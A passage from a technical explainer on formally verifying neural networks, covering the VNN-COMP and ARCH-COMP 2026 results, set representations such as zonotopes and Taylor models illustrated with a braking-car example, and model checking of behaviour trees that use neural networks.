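One split completes the proof. If a branch remained unsettled, the tool would split another ReLU within it. Once every ReLU in a branch is fixed as active or inactive, a linear program can decide whether the property holds there. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, but in the worst case it must examine every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. For networks with few inputs, a tool can split the input ranges instead. With sigmoids, splitting narrows the gap between the bounding lines but never closes it, so the tool may be unable to prove a property that holds with no margin.

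### VNN-COMP 2026

The yearly competition VNN-COMP tests verifiers on networks without a plant. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and an extended track had another 6 benchmarks with 245 queries. Each query combined a network, a property and a time limit, and the tools ran on cloud computers of equal cost.

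A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing for a query it left unsettled, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers usually did not know the right answer in advance. When tools disagreed, any tool that reported a violation had to supply an input that caused it. The organisers then ran that input through the network, allowing for small rounding differences. A false proof could therefore escape the penalty if no other tool found a counterexample.

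The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 queries in the main track, or 94%. It combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, which can handle many branches at once. The α refers to the adjustable slopes of the lower lines, which the tool tunes by gradient ascent. The β refers to a technique that includes the conditions of each split when calculating the bounds. The tool also adds linear inequalities, called cutting planes, to exclude impossible combinations of values. For smaller networks, it can pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, along with the tight bounds it has calculated.

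Vibecheck came second with 3,108 settled queries. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. It combines bound propagation, mixed-integer solving and branch-and-bound with other representations of sets. PyRAT, in third place, uses zonotopes, sets that record how quantities depend on shared unknowns. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, works more like a SAT solver, treating the state of each ReLU as a true-or-false choice and learning from combinations that turn out to be impossible.

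SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on ten of the main benchmarks. "Refuted" means that the tool found a valid counterexample.

| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
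|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Fully connected, aircraft advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Controller stability for a quadrotor | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| TLL Verify Bench | Two-level lattice, two inputs | 17,000 to 67 million | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 | Convolutional, images | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ml4acopf | Power grid, with sigmoids and trigonometry | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
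| cGAN | Image generators, some with transformers | 500,000 to 68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| TinyImageNet | Residual, images | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual, images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ViT | Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | Binarised, images | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The tool settled every query about VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, about 2,000 times as many as the vision transformers. This is partly because some VGGNet16 queries change only a single pixel, while the transformer queries allow every colour value in the image to change by 1/255 of its range. Transformers also contain more kinds of non-linear function.

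Verification also gets harder when more ReLUs are undecided, meaning that they could be on or off. The Relusplitter benchmark takes existing networks and rewrites some of them to have more undecided ReLUs while computing the same function. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 queries, but PyRAT settled only 94.

Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their hardness proof. Four tools solved all 100 problems, so instances of an NP-complete problem can be manageable at this scale.

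Tools still fail on many image networks. The benchmark Challenging Certified Training uses classifiers trained to be provably robust, meaning that small changes to an image should not change its class. α,β-CROWN left 22 of its 60 queries unsettled. The proposer deliberately made the benchmark hard by including queries that had already exceeded a limit of 1,000 seconds. The queries came from a full set of 60,000, of which about 5% had exceeded that limit. One of the six classifiers labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, but the tool could prove it both correct and robust for only 66%.

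The traffic-sign benchmark is the only one with binarised networks, and no tool proved any of its properties. The three tools that settled any of its queries are all general verifiers based on bounds, so the result does not show how well a SAT encoding would work.

On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This result calls for caution because the benchmark's proposers removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore not expose unsound tools. ACT also received penalties for 10 answers on other benchmarks. α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and Vibecheck and PyRAT received none.

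Several benchmarks come from systems that combine a neural network with other components, and the proposers had to express each system as a single network. For ml4acopf, they added the power grid's equations to the network as extra layers. For LSNC-ReLU, they replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them.

A database application in the benchmark NN4Sys originally used a tree of networks, in which the first network's prediction determined which network ran next. Verifiers could not conveniently handle this switch, so the benchmark uses one larger network trained to do the whole job. α,β-CROWN settled all 194 NN4Sys queries, but its proofs about the database application apply to the replacement network, not the original tree.

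## How is a network analysed together with differential equations?

Tools for closed loops alternate between the network and the plant. They start each control period with a set of states, and the set they compute for the end of that period becomes the start of the next. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, describe the cycle that CORA uses:

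1. Bound the network's outputs over the current set of states.
2. Combine states and outputs into one set. Each output becomes an extra variable with derivative 0, because the controller holds it constant until the next reading.
3. Bound the solutions of the differential equations over the period. This gives one set for the end of the period and another for all the moments within it.
4. Remove the extra variables from the end set and repeat.

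A safety proof needs the reachable sets for the moments within each period, because a car could touch a wall between two readings. If the braking car starts 4 to 5 metres from the wall, its speed is 2 metres per second, so it is 3 to 5 metres away during the first half second and 3 to 4 metres away at the end of it.

To prove that a system reaches a goal, a tool must show that an entire computed set of states lies inside the goal region. In the competition's unicycle benchmark, the vehicle reaches its target only at the last moment. The tool JuliaReach therefore checks the set of states at exactly 10 seconds, which is smaller than the set covering the final time interval.

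### The braking car's false alarm

The simplest way to store a set is a box, which has one interval for each variable. Suppose a tool finds the exact range of the braking car's speeds in every period, but stores position and speed as separate intervals. It calculates the lowest next position by subtracting half the highest speed from the lowest position, and the highest next position by subtracting half the lowest speed from the highest position.

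| Periods elapsed | Computed positions (m) | Speeds for the next period (m/s) | True positions (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 5 | 2 | 4 to 5 |
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 2 | 3 to 4 |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
| 3 | 1 to 2.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2 |
| 4 | 0.25 to 2.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 1.25 to 1.5 |
| 5 | −0.5 to 2.5 | | 1.125 to 1.25 |

After five periods the tool reports a collision that cannot happen. The error begins in the third period. The computed lower end of 1 metre would require a car 2 metres from the wall to drive at 2 metres per second, but at that distance the network always chooses 1 metre per second.

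Splitting the starting interval delays the false alarm but cannot prevent it, however small the pieces. While the car is between 1 and 3 metres from the wall, the true interval halves in width every period, but the computed one becomes 50% wider. If the tool cuts the starting interval into ten pieces of 0.1 metres and follows each one separately, the false alarm comes after 11 periods, and smaller pieces delay it further. Once a computed interval extends below 1 metre, its upper end stops moving and its lower end falls by the same amount every period.

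The remedy is to keep the link between position and speed. Between 1 and 3 metres the speed is x − 1, so the next position is

x⁺ = x − 0.5(x − 1) = 0.5x + 0.5.

For a starting interval of 2 to 3 metres, this formula gives the table's true positions in every later period, and the false alarm disappears.

A tool can keep the link by writing both quantities in terms of the same unknown. Let a be any number from −1 to 1. A position between 2 and 3 metres is 2.5 + 0.5a, and the speed at that position is 1.5 + 0.5a. The next position is

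(2.5 + 0.5a) − 0.5(1.5 + 0.5a) = 1.75 + 0.25a,

which runs from 1.5 to 2. Separate intervals amount to giving the speed an unknown of its own, b. The next position is then 1.75 + 0.5a − 0.25b, which runs from 1 to 2.5.

### Zonotopes, Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes

A zonotope is a set in which every variable equals a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. It can represent any linear relationship between variables. A zonotope can represent the result of a network's weighted sums exactly, but it can only approximate the result of a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative.

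Suppose the braking car starts between 2 and 4 metres from the wall, at 3 + a, where a lies between −1 and 1. The second ReLU's input is a, so the ReLU could be on or off. A zonotope can enclose its output in the band 0.5a + 0.25 + 0.25b, where b is a new unknown between −1 and 1 that represents the error. The speed is then 1.75 + 0.5a − 0.25b and the next position is 2.125 + 0.75a + 0.125b, which ranges from 1.25 to 3 metres, compared with a true range of 1.5 to 3 metres.

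A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the unknowns, so it can follow the bend in the ReLU more closely. For this case, one of Kochdumper and colleagues' formulas replaces the ReLU with 0.25(a + 1)², which is never below the ReLU and exceeds it by at most 0.25. The error band is half as thick as the zonotope's. The next position is now

2.0625 + 0.75a + 0.125a² + 0.0625b,

and its lowest value is 1.375.

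A Taylor model also consists of polynomials in shared unknowns, but it adds a separate error interval to each variable. A polynomial zonotope can keep the errors of different variables linked, which Kochdumper and colleagues give as one reason why its errors grow more slowly.

Taylor models suit the plant because they can treat time as one of the unknowns. If the braking car starts a period between 2 and 3 metres from the wall, its position t seconds later is 2.5 + 0.5a − t(1.5 + 0.5a). This expression contains the product of t and a, which a zonotope would have to replace with a new, unrelated unknown.

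| Form of set | Next positions from 2 to 4 m | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 1 to 3.5 | All links between variables |
| Zonotope | 1.25 to 3 | Curved links |
| Taylor model | 1.375 to 3 | Links between the errors of different variables |
| Polynomial zonotope | 1.375 to 3 | Whatever the tool discards to limit the number of terms |
| True set | 1.5 to 3 | |

Richer set representations take more computation. Every quadratic approximation adds terms to a polynomial zonotope, so tools for deep networks regularly replace many terms with a few simpler ones that cover them.

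Converting one form into another can also lose links. To turn the polynomial zonotope above into an ordinary zonotope, a tool must replace 0.125a², which lies between 0 and 0.125, with 0.0625 plus or minus 0.0625. The result again runs from 1.25 to 3 metres, which cancels the gain in precision.

### Curved motion

The braking car moves at constant speed within each period, so its motion has an exact formula. For most plants, tools divide the period into short steps, approximate the solution in each step by a polynomial in time, and bound the error.

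For the equation dx/dt = −x, with x starting at some x₀ between 1 and 2 and a step of 0.1 seconds, the quadratic approximation of the solution is x₀(1 − t + t²/2). Its error is at most 0.1³/6 times the largest size of the solution's third derivative during the step. The third derivative is −x, and x never exceeds 2, so the error is at most about 0.0003. If the equations contain sines or products, the tool first finds a rough box that contains the solution during the whole step, then bounds the derivatives over that box.

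Most tools obtain their polynomials from Taylor expansions, which match a function at a single point. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves that this limits how wide a set the polynomials can cover. The sigmoid is smooth for all real inputs but becomes infinite at the imaginary points πi and −πi. Its Taylor expansion around 0 therefore converges only for inputs between −π and π, and beyond that range adding terms increases the error. For a sharper sigmoid σ(x/τ), with τ < 1, the range shrinks to between −πτ and πτ.

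Xie and Alanwar use Chebyshev polynomials, which fit a function over a whole interval and have no such limit. They tested both methods on TORA, a competition benchmark in which a rotating weight steadies a cart on a spring. With the sigmoid controller, the Taylor method could follow starting sets up to 76 times as wide as the competition's before the sets it computed grew too large to be useful, while the Chebyshev method could follow sets up to 102 times as wide.

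At the width used in the competition, the two results agreed to eight digits, so the change matters only for much wider sets. These proofs also cover only a step-by-step numerical approximation of the plant. To cover the differential equations themselves, a tool would have to bound the error of that approximation and the plant's motion within each step.

### How the tools keep the link

Two early tools were NNV and Verisig. NNV used CORA for the plant and a separate method for the network, and it lost links whenever it converted sets between the two. Verisig kept the links by translating networks into differential equations, but the many extra variables made it slow. Kochdumper and colleagues compared published times for cruise control with a tanh controller. Verisig failed, its successor Verisig 2.0 took 1,512 seconds, and CORA took 2 seconds. The times come from different computers, but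 hardware alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

CORA now represents both states and network outputs as polynomial zonotopes, and keeps the unknowns they share when it combines them. For the braking car, position and speed would both depend on the same a, as in the calculation above.

JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) describes a conversion between the two that is designed to limit the loss of information. JuliaReach converts the states to a zonotope only to compute the network's outputs. It then returns to the original Taylor model and updates only the control inputs, which preserves the links among the state variables.

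The published algorithm, however, gives the new inputs their own unknowns. It therefore loses the link between state and input in every period, and on the braking car it would give the same false alarm as separate boxes. JuliaReach can compensate by splitting the starting set, at least over a limited time.

CROWN-Reach uses CROWN, the bound-propagation method behind α,β-CROWN, to compute linear bounds on the network's outputs. These bounds are expressions in the network's inputs, so the tool can combine them with the plant's Taylor models. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) explains how a similar tool combines them. That tool forces the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, so together they form one linear expression plus an error interval, which is a simple Taylor model. For the braking car between 2 and 4 metres,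 such bounds place the speed within 0.25 of 0.5x + 0.25.

If the plant moves in discrete steps, a verifier can treat the network and the plant as a single function. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) bounds this function over a set of states and repeats this for each step. For the braking car, the function is x − 0.5·N(x), and between 2 and 3 metres both linear bounds equal 0.5x + 0.5. Bounding the network and plant together preserves the link between state and action within each step. If the verifier then stores the result as a box, it loses the links between different state variables before the next step.

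*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) avoids this loss by keeping the same unknowns throughout the loop. The method also uses these unknowns to decide how to split the starting set.

The tool immrax gives the lower and upper ends of each variable's interval their own differential equations. A single run of this doubled system encloses every run of the original. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) describes an early version of the method. The method finds how fast the lower end can fall by checking only states in which the variable equals that end, while the other variables can take any value in their intervals.

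For the braking car, the lower end therefore moves at the speed the network sets at that exact position, which preserves the link between position and speed. With several state variables, boxes still lose the links among the variables. In 2026, immrax's developers used a second method for most benchmarks. It uses polytopes, whose faces can slant to follow these links.

### Plants that switch modes

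Some plants switch between differential equations, for example when a gearbox shifts or a robot's foot touches the ground. A tool that analyses such a plant as a hybrid automaton computes the reachable states in the current mode and finds those that meet the switching condition. It applies any sudden change in the variables to those states, then continues with the new mode's equations.

Suppose the ground within 2.5 metres of the wall is rough and halves the braking car's actual speed. The car begins a period between 3 and 4 metres from the wall with a commanded speed of 2 metres per second. If it starts more than 3.5 metres away, it stays on smooth ground and ends the period between 2.5 and 3 metres from the wall. Otherwise, it reaches the rough ground after 0.25 to 0.5 seconds, continues at 1 metre per second and ends between 2.25 and 2.5 metres from the wall.

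The tool now has two sets. It can track both separately, although the number of sets can then double with every switch, or merge them into one, which may add states that the system cannot reach. Here the two intervals join exactly, so merging adds no states, but in several dimensions a single set around both usually includes extra states.

The competition does not test this kind of switch. Its only benchmark with discrete modes is VerticalCAS, which switches between networks. CROWN-Reach handles this by checking at every step that the whole set of states leads to the same advice.

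The VerticalCAS specification lets the pilot choose from several accelerations in response to most advice. The organisers let tools analyse only one at each step, either the middle value or the one that brings the aircraft closest together. The 2026 proofs cover only these choices, so they do not prove the original specification.

### Results from 2026

In the 2026 competition, Sasaki and colleagues used one server to run CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach on 12 benchmarks, some of which have several controllers or starting conditions. The table leaves out immrax because its model omits the hold between readings.

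Times are in seconds. "Refuted" means the tool reported a run that breaks the specification, and "open" means it reached no verdict for the full starting set. "3 × 64" means three hidden layers of 64 neurons. The sizes for the single pendulum, the airplane and TORA's ReLU controller come from Kochdumper and colleagues. A dash marks a size that neither source gives.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Control periods (total time) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
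|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 (5 s) | Proved, 3.2 | Proved, 2.9 | Proved, 0.5 |
| TORA, ReLU | 4 | 3 × 100 | 20 (20 s) | Proved, 9.0 | Proved, 2.9 | Proved, 66 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4 | 3 × 20 | 10 (5 s) | Proved, 4.7 | Proved, 7.1 | Proved, 0.1 |
| TORA, tanh | 4 | 3 × 20 | 10 (5 s) | Proved, 2.4 | Proved, 5.9 | Proved, 0.1 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 (10 s) | Proved, 8.0 | Proved, 10.5 | Proved, 7.1 |
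| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the previous advice | Nine networks, each 5 × 20 | 10 (10 s) | 3 proved, 5 refuted | 3 proved, 5 refuted | 2 proved, 2 refuted |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 × 25 | 20 (1 s) | Proved, 4.1 | Proved, 0.6 | Proved, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | – | 20 (1 s) | Open | Proved, 67 | Proved, 825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 4 | – | 20 (0.4 s) | Refuted, 5.6 | Refuted, 1.2 | Refuted, 0.4 |
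| Airplane | 12 | 3 × 100 | 20 (2 s) | Refuted, 6.8 | Refuted, 6.1 | Refuted, 1.9 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 (3 s) | Proved, 5.2 | Proved, 3.2 | Proved, 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 (5 s) | Proved, 33 | Proved, 3,466 | Open |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 (40 s) | Open | No result | Open |
| Navigation, standard | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 (6 s) | Proved, 412 | Proved, 135 | Open |
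| Navigation, robust | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 (6 s) | Proved, 2.3 | Proved, 22 | Proved, 7.6 |
| CartPole | 4 | – | 500 (10 s) | Open | Open | No result |

No tool solved docking or CartPole for the full starting set. CORA proved CartPole for a set with 40% of the original width in each of the four variables, or about 2.6% of the original volume. A CartPole proof must cover 500 control periods, and the organisers suspect that such frequent interaction between the network and the plant makes the computed sets grow. JuliaReach proved docking after halving the range of starting velocities. The organisers attribute docking's difficulty to its specification, a curved limit on speed that depends on the distance between the two spacecraft.

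Splitting the starting set accounts for many of the long run times. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour to prove a property that CORA proved in 33 seconds. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set one hundredth as wide in each of six variables. On the double pendulum, where CORA reached no verdict, CROWN-Reach succeeded with 225 pieces and JuliaReach with 72. JuliaReach also needed 240 pieces for TORA's ReLU controller but no splitting for TORA's other two controllers.

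Training can make verification much easier. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and task, but the robust one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. The labels on the double-pendulum controllers are less informative. The "more robust" controller must meet a stricter limit, and all three tools found that it fails.

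The tool immrax produced results for six cases, most in less than a second. It proved the specifications for cruise control, the robust navigation controller and TORA's sigmoid and tanh controllers. On the single pendulum it found a violation, while the other three tools proved the specification. These results do not contradict each other, because the controller in immrax's model reacts continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds. For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as a refutation in their results table but describe it as a verification in their text.

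Most of the proofs cover small starting sets and short time horizons. In attitude control, each of the six variables starts within an interval of width 0.01. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons, far fewer than many of the networks that verifiers can handle when no differential equations are involved. The tools' developers also chose settings for individual benchmarks by hand, so the running times do not show how quickly a newcomer could verify a new system.

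### Changes since 2025

The 2025 competition used the same 12 benchmarks and type of server as in 2026, so the results are easy to compare. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five tools, including NNV, which did not take part in 2026. The four returning tools have the same verdicts in both years' tables. From 2024 to 2025, the returning tools gained only one proof, by CORA.

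JuliaReach became faster on several of the slower benchmarks after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries. Its time fell from 232 to 66 seconds on TORA's ReLU controller and from 40 to 14 minutes on the double pendulum. It slowed somewhat on a few others, such as attitude control, where its time rose from 5.7 to 7.2 seconds.

NNV's absence did not reduce the number of solved benchmarks, because other tools had solved everything that NNV solved in 2025. On the single pendulum that year, NNV split the starting set into 1,400 pieces and took 99 seconds, while JuliaReach needed 12 pieces and 11 seconds, and CROWN-Reach took 0.6 seconds.

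## How is a network analysed together with a state machine or planner?

Reachability tools track sets of states forward for a fixed time. If a system has finitely many states, a model checker can keep adding successor states until it finds no new ones, and its result then holds for runs of any length. State machines and planners often have finitely many states, but continuous positions have infinitely many possible values, so the translation has to make both the positions and the networks that take them as input finite.

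### The braking car as a finite transition system

We can divide the road into one-metre cells, where the cell [4, 5) contains every distance from 4 metres up to but not including 5. We draw an arrow from one cell to another if at least one position in the first leads to a position in the second at the next reading.

The car starts in [4, 5) or, if it is exactly 5 metres away, in [5, 6). At 3 metres or more it covers 1 metre per period, so each cell leads to the next one down. Between 1 and 3 metres, the next position is 0.5x + 0.5. From [2, 3) the car therefore reaches positions from 1.5 up to 2, which all lie in [1, 2). From [1, 2) it reaches positions from 1 up to 1.5, which lie in the same cell:

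[5, 6) → [4, 5) → [3, 4) → [2, 3) → [1, 2) → [1, 2) → …

The search ends here because there are no new cells to visit. None of the five cells contains the wall, so every reading is safe, however long the car runs. The model leaves out the motion between readings, but the car never reverses, so its position between two readings lies between the positions at those readings.

A tool can check each arrow with a query about one pass through the network. For example, it can check whether any x in [2, 3) makes x − 0.5·N(x) fall outside [1, 2). This method enlarges the set at every step, as does the box method, which gave a false alarm after five periods. But here the set stops growing once it fills [1, 2), because that cell leads only to itself.

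The result depends on where the cell boundaries are. Cells of width 2 starting at 0 give a false alarm, because [2, 4) leads to [0, 2), which contains the wall. Splitting [0, 2) at 1 removes the false alarm, because no position in [2, 4) leads below 1.5. Two cells split at 1 metre would be enough, because x ≥ 1 is an invariant.

Some true properties of the car cannot be proved using unit cells. For example, "x eventually falls below 1.1" is true, because even from 5 metres the seventh reading after the start is 1.0625. In the model, however, the car stays in [1, 2) forever, and the model does not record where in that cell it is, so the car could be at 1.9 every time.

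An extra cut at 1.1 is not enough. A car at 1.9 moves to 1.45, so [1.1, 2) has an arrow to itself, and the model allows the car to follow that arrow forever. Cuts at 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 do work:

[1.8, 2) → [1.4, 1.8) → [1.2, 1.4) → [1.1, 1.2) → [1, 1.1)

Each of these cells is narrow enough that halving the distance to the 1-metre mark once takes the car out of it.

The cell model includes all the car's runs, so anything proved about every run of the model also holds for the car. However, proving that the model has a particular run does not show that the car has it too. With cells of width 2, for example, the cell [4, 6) has an arrow to itself, so the model has a run that stays there forever, which the car cannot do.

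### Behaviour trees

The leaves of a behaviour tree are checks, which test a condition, and actions, which change variables. When a node runs, it returns success, failure or "running", which means it needs more time. A sequence runs its children from left to right and stops as soon as one fails or returns "running". A selector also runs them from left to right, but stops as soon as one succeeds or returns "running". Libraries differ on some details, and the tool BehaVerify follows the Python library PyTrees.

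Serbinowska and colleagues illustrate this with a behaviour tree that steers a drone on a grid. The root of the tree is a selector with two children. The first is a sequence that checks whether the drone has reached its goal and, if so, requests a new one. The second is an action that picks a direction.

Suppose the drone and its goal are both at (0, 0). On the first tick, or signal, the check succeeds. The next leaf requests a new goal and returns "running", so the selector stops before reaching the action that picks a direction. Between ticks, the environment places the new goal at (2, 3). On the second tick, the check fails, so the sequence fails and the selector moves on to the action, which picks north. The environment then moves the drone to (0, 1).

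In this version the action may pick any direction, so the drone could fly north and south forever and is not guaranteed to reach its goal. However, the goal always remains reachable, because some series of moves leads there from every position. Only a branching-time logic, such as computation tree logic, can express the property that the goal always remains reachable.

If every variable has a finite range, a behaviour tree and its environment form a finite transition system. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (Serbinowska, Robinette and colleagues, 2024) proved that behaviour trees with unbounded whole numbers can compute anything a Turing machine can. No algorithm can therefore settle every question about such trees.

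### Fastforwarding

BehaVerify translates a tree into nuXmv's language with an encoding called fastforwarding, which turns each tick into a single transition. Serbinowska and colleagues already had an encoding in 2022 that computed the whole tree in one step. The obvious translation would make every visit to a node a separate transition. The two ticks above would then take 15 transitions, and the model would also have to record which node is active and what each leaf has returned.

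Fastforwarding works because each node runs at most once per tick, in an order that the tree fixes. BehaVerify gives a variable a new version, called a stage, for each node that might change it. Suppose one node may add 1 to x and a later node may double it. Stage 0 is the value of x at the start of the tick. Stage 1 is stage 0 plus 1 if the first node runs, and otherwise equals stage 0. Stage 2 is twice stage 1 if the second node runs, and otherwise equals stage 1. Stages 1 and 2 are formulas that nuXmv substitutes wherever they are used, so they add no states to the model. Only a free choice within the tick, such as the drone's choice of direction, needs an extra variable.

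Serbinowska and colleagues argue that fastforwarding is not an abstraction, because it merges steps without losing information. Their formal definition of a behaviour tree already treats a tick as one step, and fastforwarding builds exactly those steps. If a node makes a free choice during a tick, the model has a separate transition for each option. The model is therefore bisimilar to the definition, meaning that matching states have the same values and every step from one state has a counterpart from the other that also leads to matching states. Bisimilar models satisfy the same formulas of CTL*, a logic that includes both linear temporal logic and computation tree logic.

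The argument covers properties of the state between ticks. A specification can also refer to values within a tick by their stage. The argument relies on the definition's assumptions that nodes return instantly and that the environment does not change during a tick. If an obstacle moves while a real robot is working through its tree, the model may not include that run.

Serbinowska and colleagues compared the two encodings on trees of increasing size, with a five-minute limit. Both gave the same verdict whenever the node-by-node encoding finished. The table gives times in seconds.

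| Nodes | Branching-time property: fastforwarding | Branching-time property: node by node | Linear-time property: fastforwarding | Linear-time property: node by node | Total states: fastforwarding | Total states: node by node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 3.54 | 2⁸ | 2⁷¹ |
| 135 | 0.06 | 4.62 | 1.31 | 35.49 | 2⁹ | 2¹²³ |
| 263 | 0.11 | 53.03 | 4.27 | Timeout | 2¹⁰ | 2²²⁷ |
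| 519 | 0.24 | Timeout | 13.62 | Timeout | 2¹¹ | – |
| 2,055 | 2.24 | Timeout | 153.65 | Timeout | 2¹³ | – |

The totals include every combination of values, even those the tree cannot reach. At 263 nodes, the reachable states number about 770 with fastforwarding and 74,000 without it, a much smaller difference than between the totals. With fastforwarding, the number of states depends on the variables, not on the number of nodes. It grows in this benchmark only because larger trees have a counter with a larger range.

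Faster checks also let engineers test more properties. Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt a published drone controller as closely as their tool allowed and checked whether the drone lands when its battery is critical. It does not always land, because one sequence node resumes at the child that was running on the previous tick and skips the battery checks. The original specification had not covered this.

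### Networks as lookup tables

A leaf of the tree can call a neural network to choose an action or set a variable. In table mode, BehaVerify runs the network on every possible combination of inputs and writes each result as a row in the nuXmv model. The inputs must therefore be whole numbers with finite ranges. The model contains this table instead of the network's weights, and the table is exact for those inputs. For the braking car, an engineer would have to round the distance first, and rounding to whole centimetres would give about 500 rows.

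BehaVerify also has symbolic modes, which write out each layer's sums and ReLUs as formulas over real numbers or fixed-width binary numbers. These modes avoid listing the inputs, but the model checker has to process the formulas for every neuron.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification*, Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025) compared writing a network's calculation into a nuXmv model with using a table, on a small grid. The calculation used 100-bit fixed-point numbers. With this method, nuXmv took 53 seconds to prove that a drone never enters an obstacle when the network had 100 hidden neurons, and 153 seconds when it had 300. With a table, it took about 0.07 seconds in both cases. Nearly all the time went into building the model.

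A table needs one row for each combination of inputs. The drone's network takes four inputs, the two coordinates of the drone and the two of its goal. If each can take 10 values, the table has 10,000 rows, and with 50 values it has 6.25 million. On a 50 by 50 grid, nuXmv proved in 29 seconds that the drone avoids obstacles. Serbinowska and colleagues also tried to check that the drone always reaches its goal, but stopped the run after an hour.

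The number of rows only partly indicates how difficult the analysis will be. In a simplified version of the aircraft system ACAS Xu, the tree selects one of five networks according to the previous advice. This system has 456,775 possible inputs, far fewer than the large grid, but nuXmv took almost two minutes to build the model and had not finished checking it after another ten. Serbinowska and colleagues suspect that the five tables, which all set the same variable, cause the problem.

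Serbinowska and colleagues also put the ACAS Xu networks in a closed loop with moving aircraft. nuXmv proved in about 50 seconds, including the time to build the model, that the aircraft stay at least 200 feet apart. But the model rounds positions heavily and checks the distance only every six seconds, so the aircraft could collide between checks. They therefore present this as a demonstration and make no claim about the real system.

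### A drone that stops short of its goal

For the 2026 version of BehaVerify, Serbinowska and colleagues tested a drone on a 10 by 10 grid with 22 obstacles. They trained two networks to replace A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. Each network has one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons and outputs a move in one of four directions or no move. One network matched all its training examples, and the other matched 99.95%.

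BehaVerify stored each network as a table of 10,000 rows, and nuXmv checked two properties:

- Obstacle avoidance: the drone is never in an obstacle.
- Progress: at every point of every run, either the goal lies inside an obstacle or the drone eventually reaches it.

| | Network with 100% training accuracy | Network with 99.95% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.55 s | 0.54 s |
| Obstacle avoidance | Proved, 0.87 s | Proved, 0.95 s |
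| Progress | Proved, 9.24 s | Refuted, 33.15 s |

In the counterexample, the less accurate network keeps choosing an action that makes no progress, so the drone stops and never reaches its goal. The drone is still safe because it doesn't hit anything while stopped.

Serbinowska and colleagues say that a query about the network alone cannot easily express this failure. A search of the table could find rows where the drone stops away from its goal, but it would not show whether the drone ever reaches those positions. It would also miss a drone that moves back and forth between two squares forever, because each move could look reasonable on its own.

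The proofs are exact for these networks on this grid. They rely on the drone moving exactly one square in the chosen direction, so they do not cover drift or positions between squares.

### Predicate abstraction of learned policies

A policy is a rule that selects an action in each state, and reinforcement learning often produces policies in the form of neural networks. Most verifiers check one decision at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) includes a table of methods, only three of which analyse more than one step. The survey also notes that a policy influences which states come later, so small errors can add up over a long run.

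Planning problems often have too many states for a lookup table. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) instead groups states by which predicates are true in them. A predicate is a condition on the state variables, such as x ≥ 3 or x ≤ y, and each group is called an abstract state. The car's unit cells are abstract states defined by the predicates x ≥ 1, x ≥ 2 and so on.

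To decide whether an action leads from abstract state A to abstract state B, the tool asks an SMT solver for a real state that meets four conditions:

- It belongs to A.
- The rules allow the action there.
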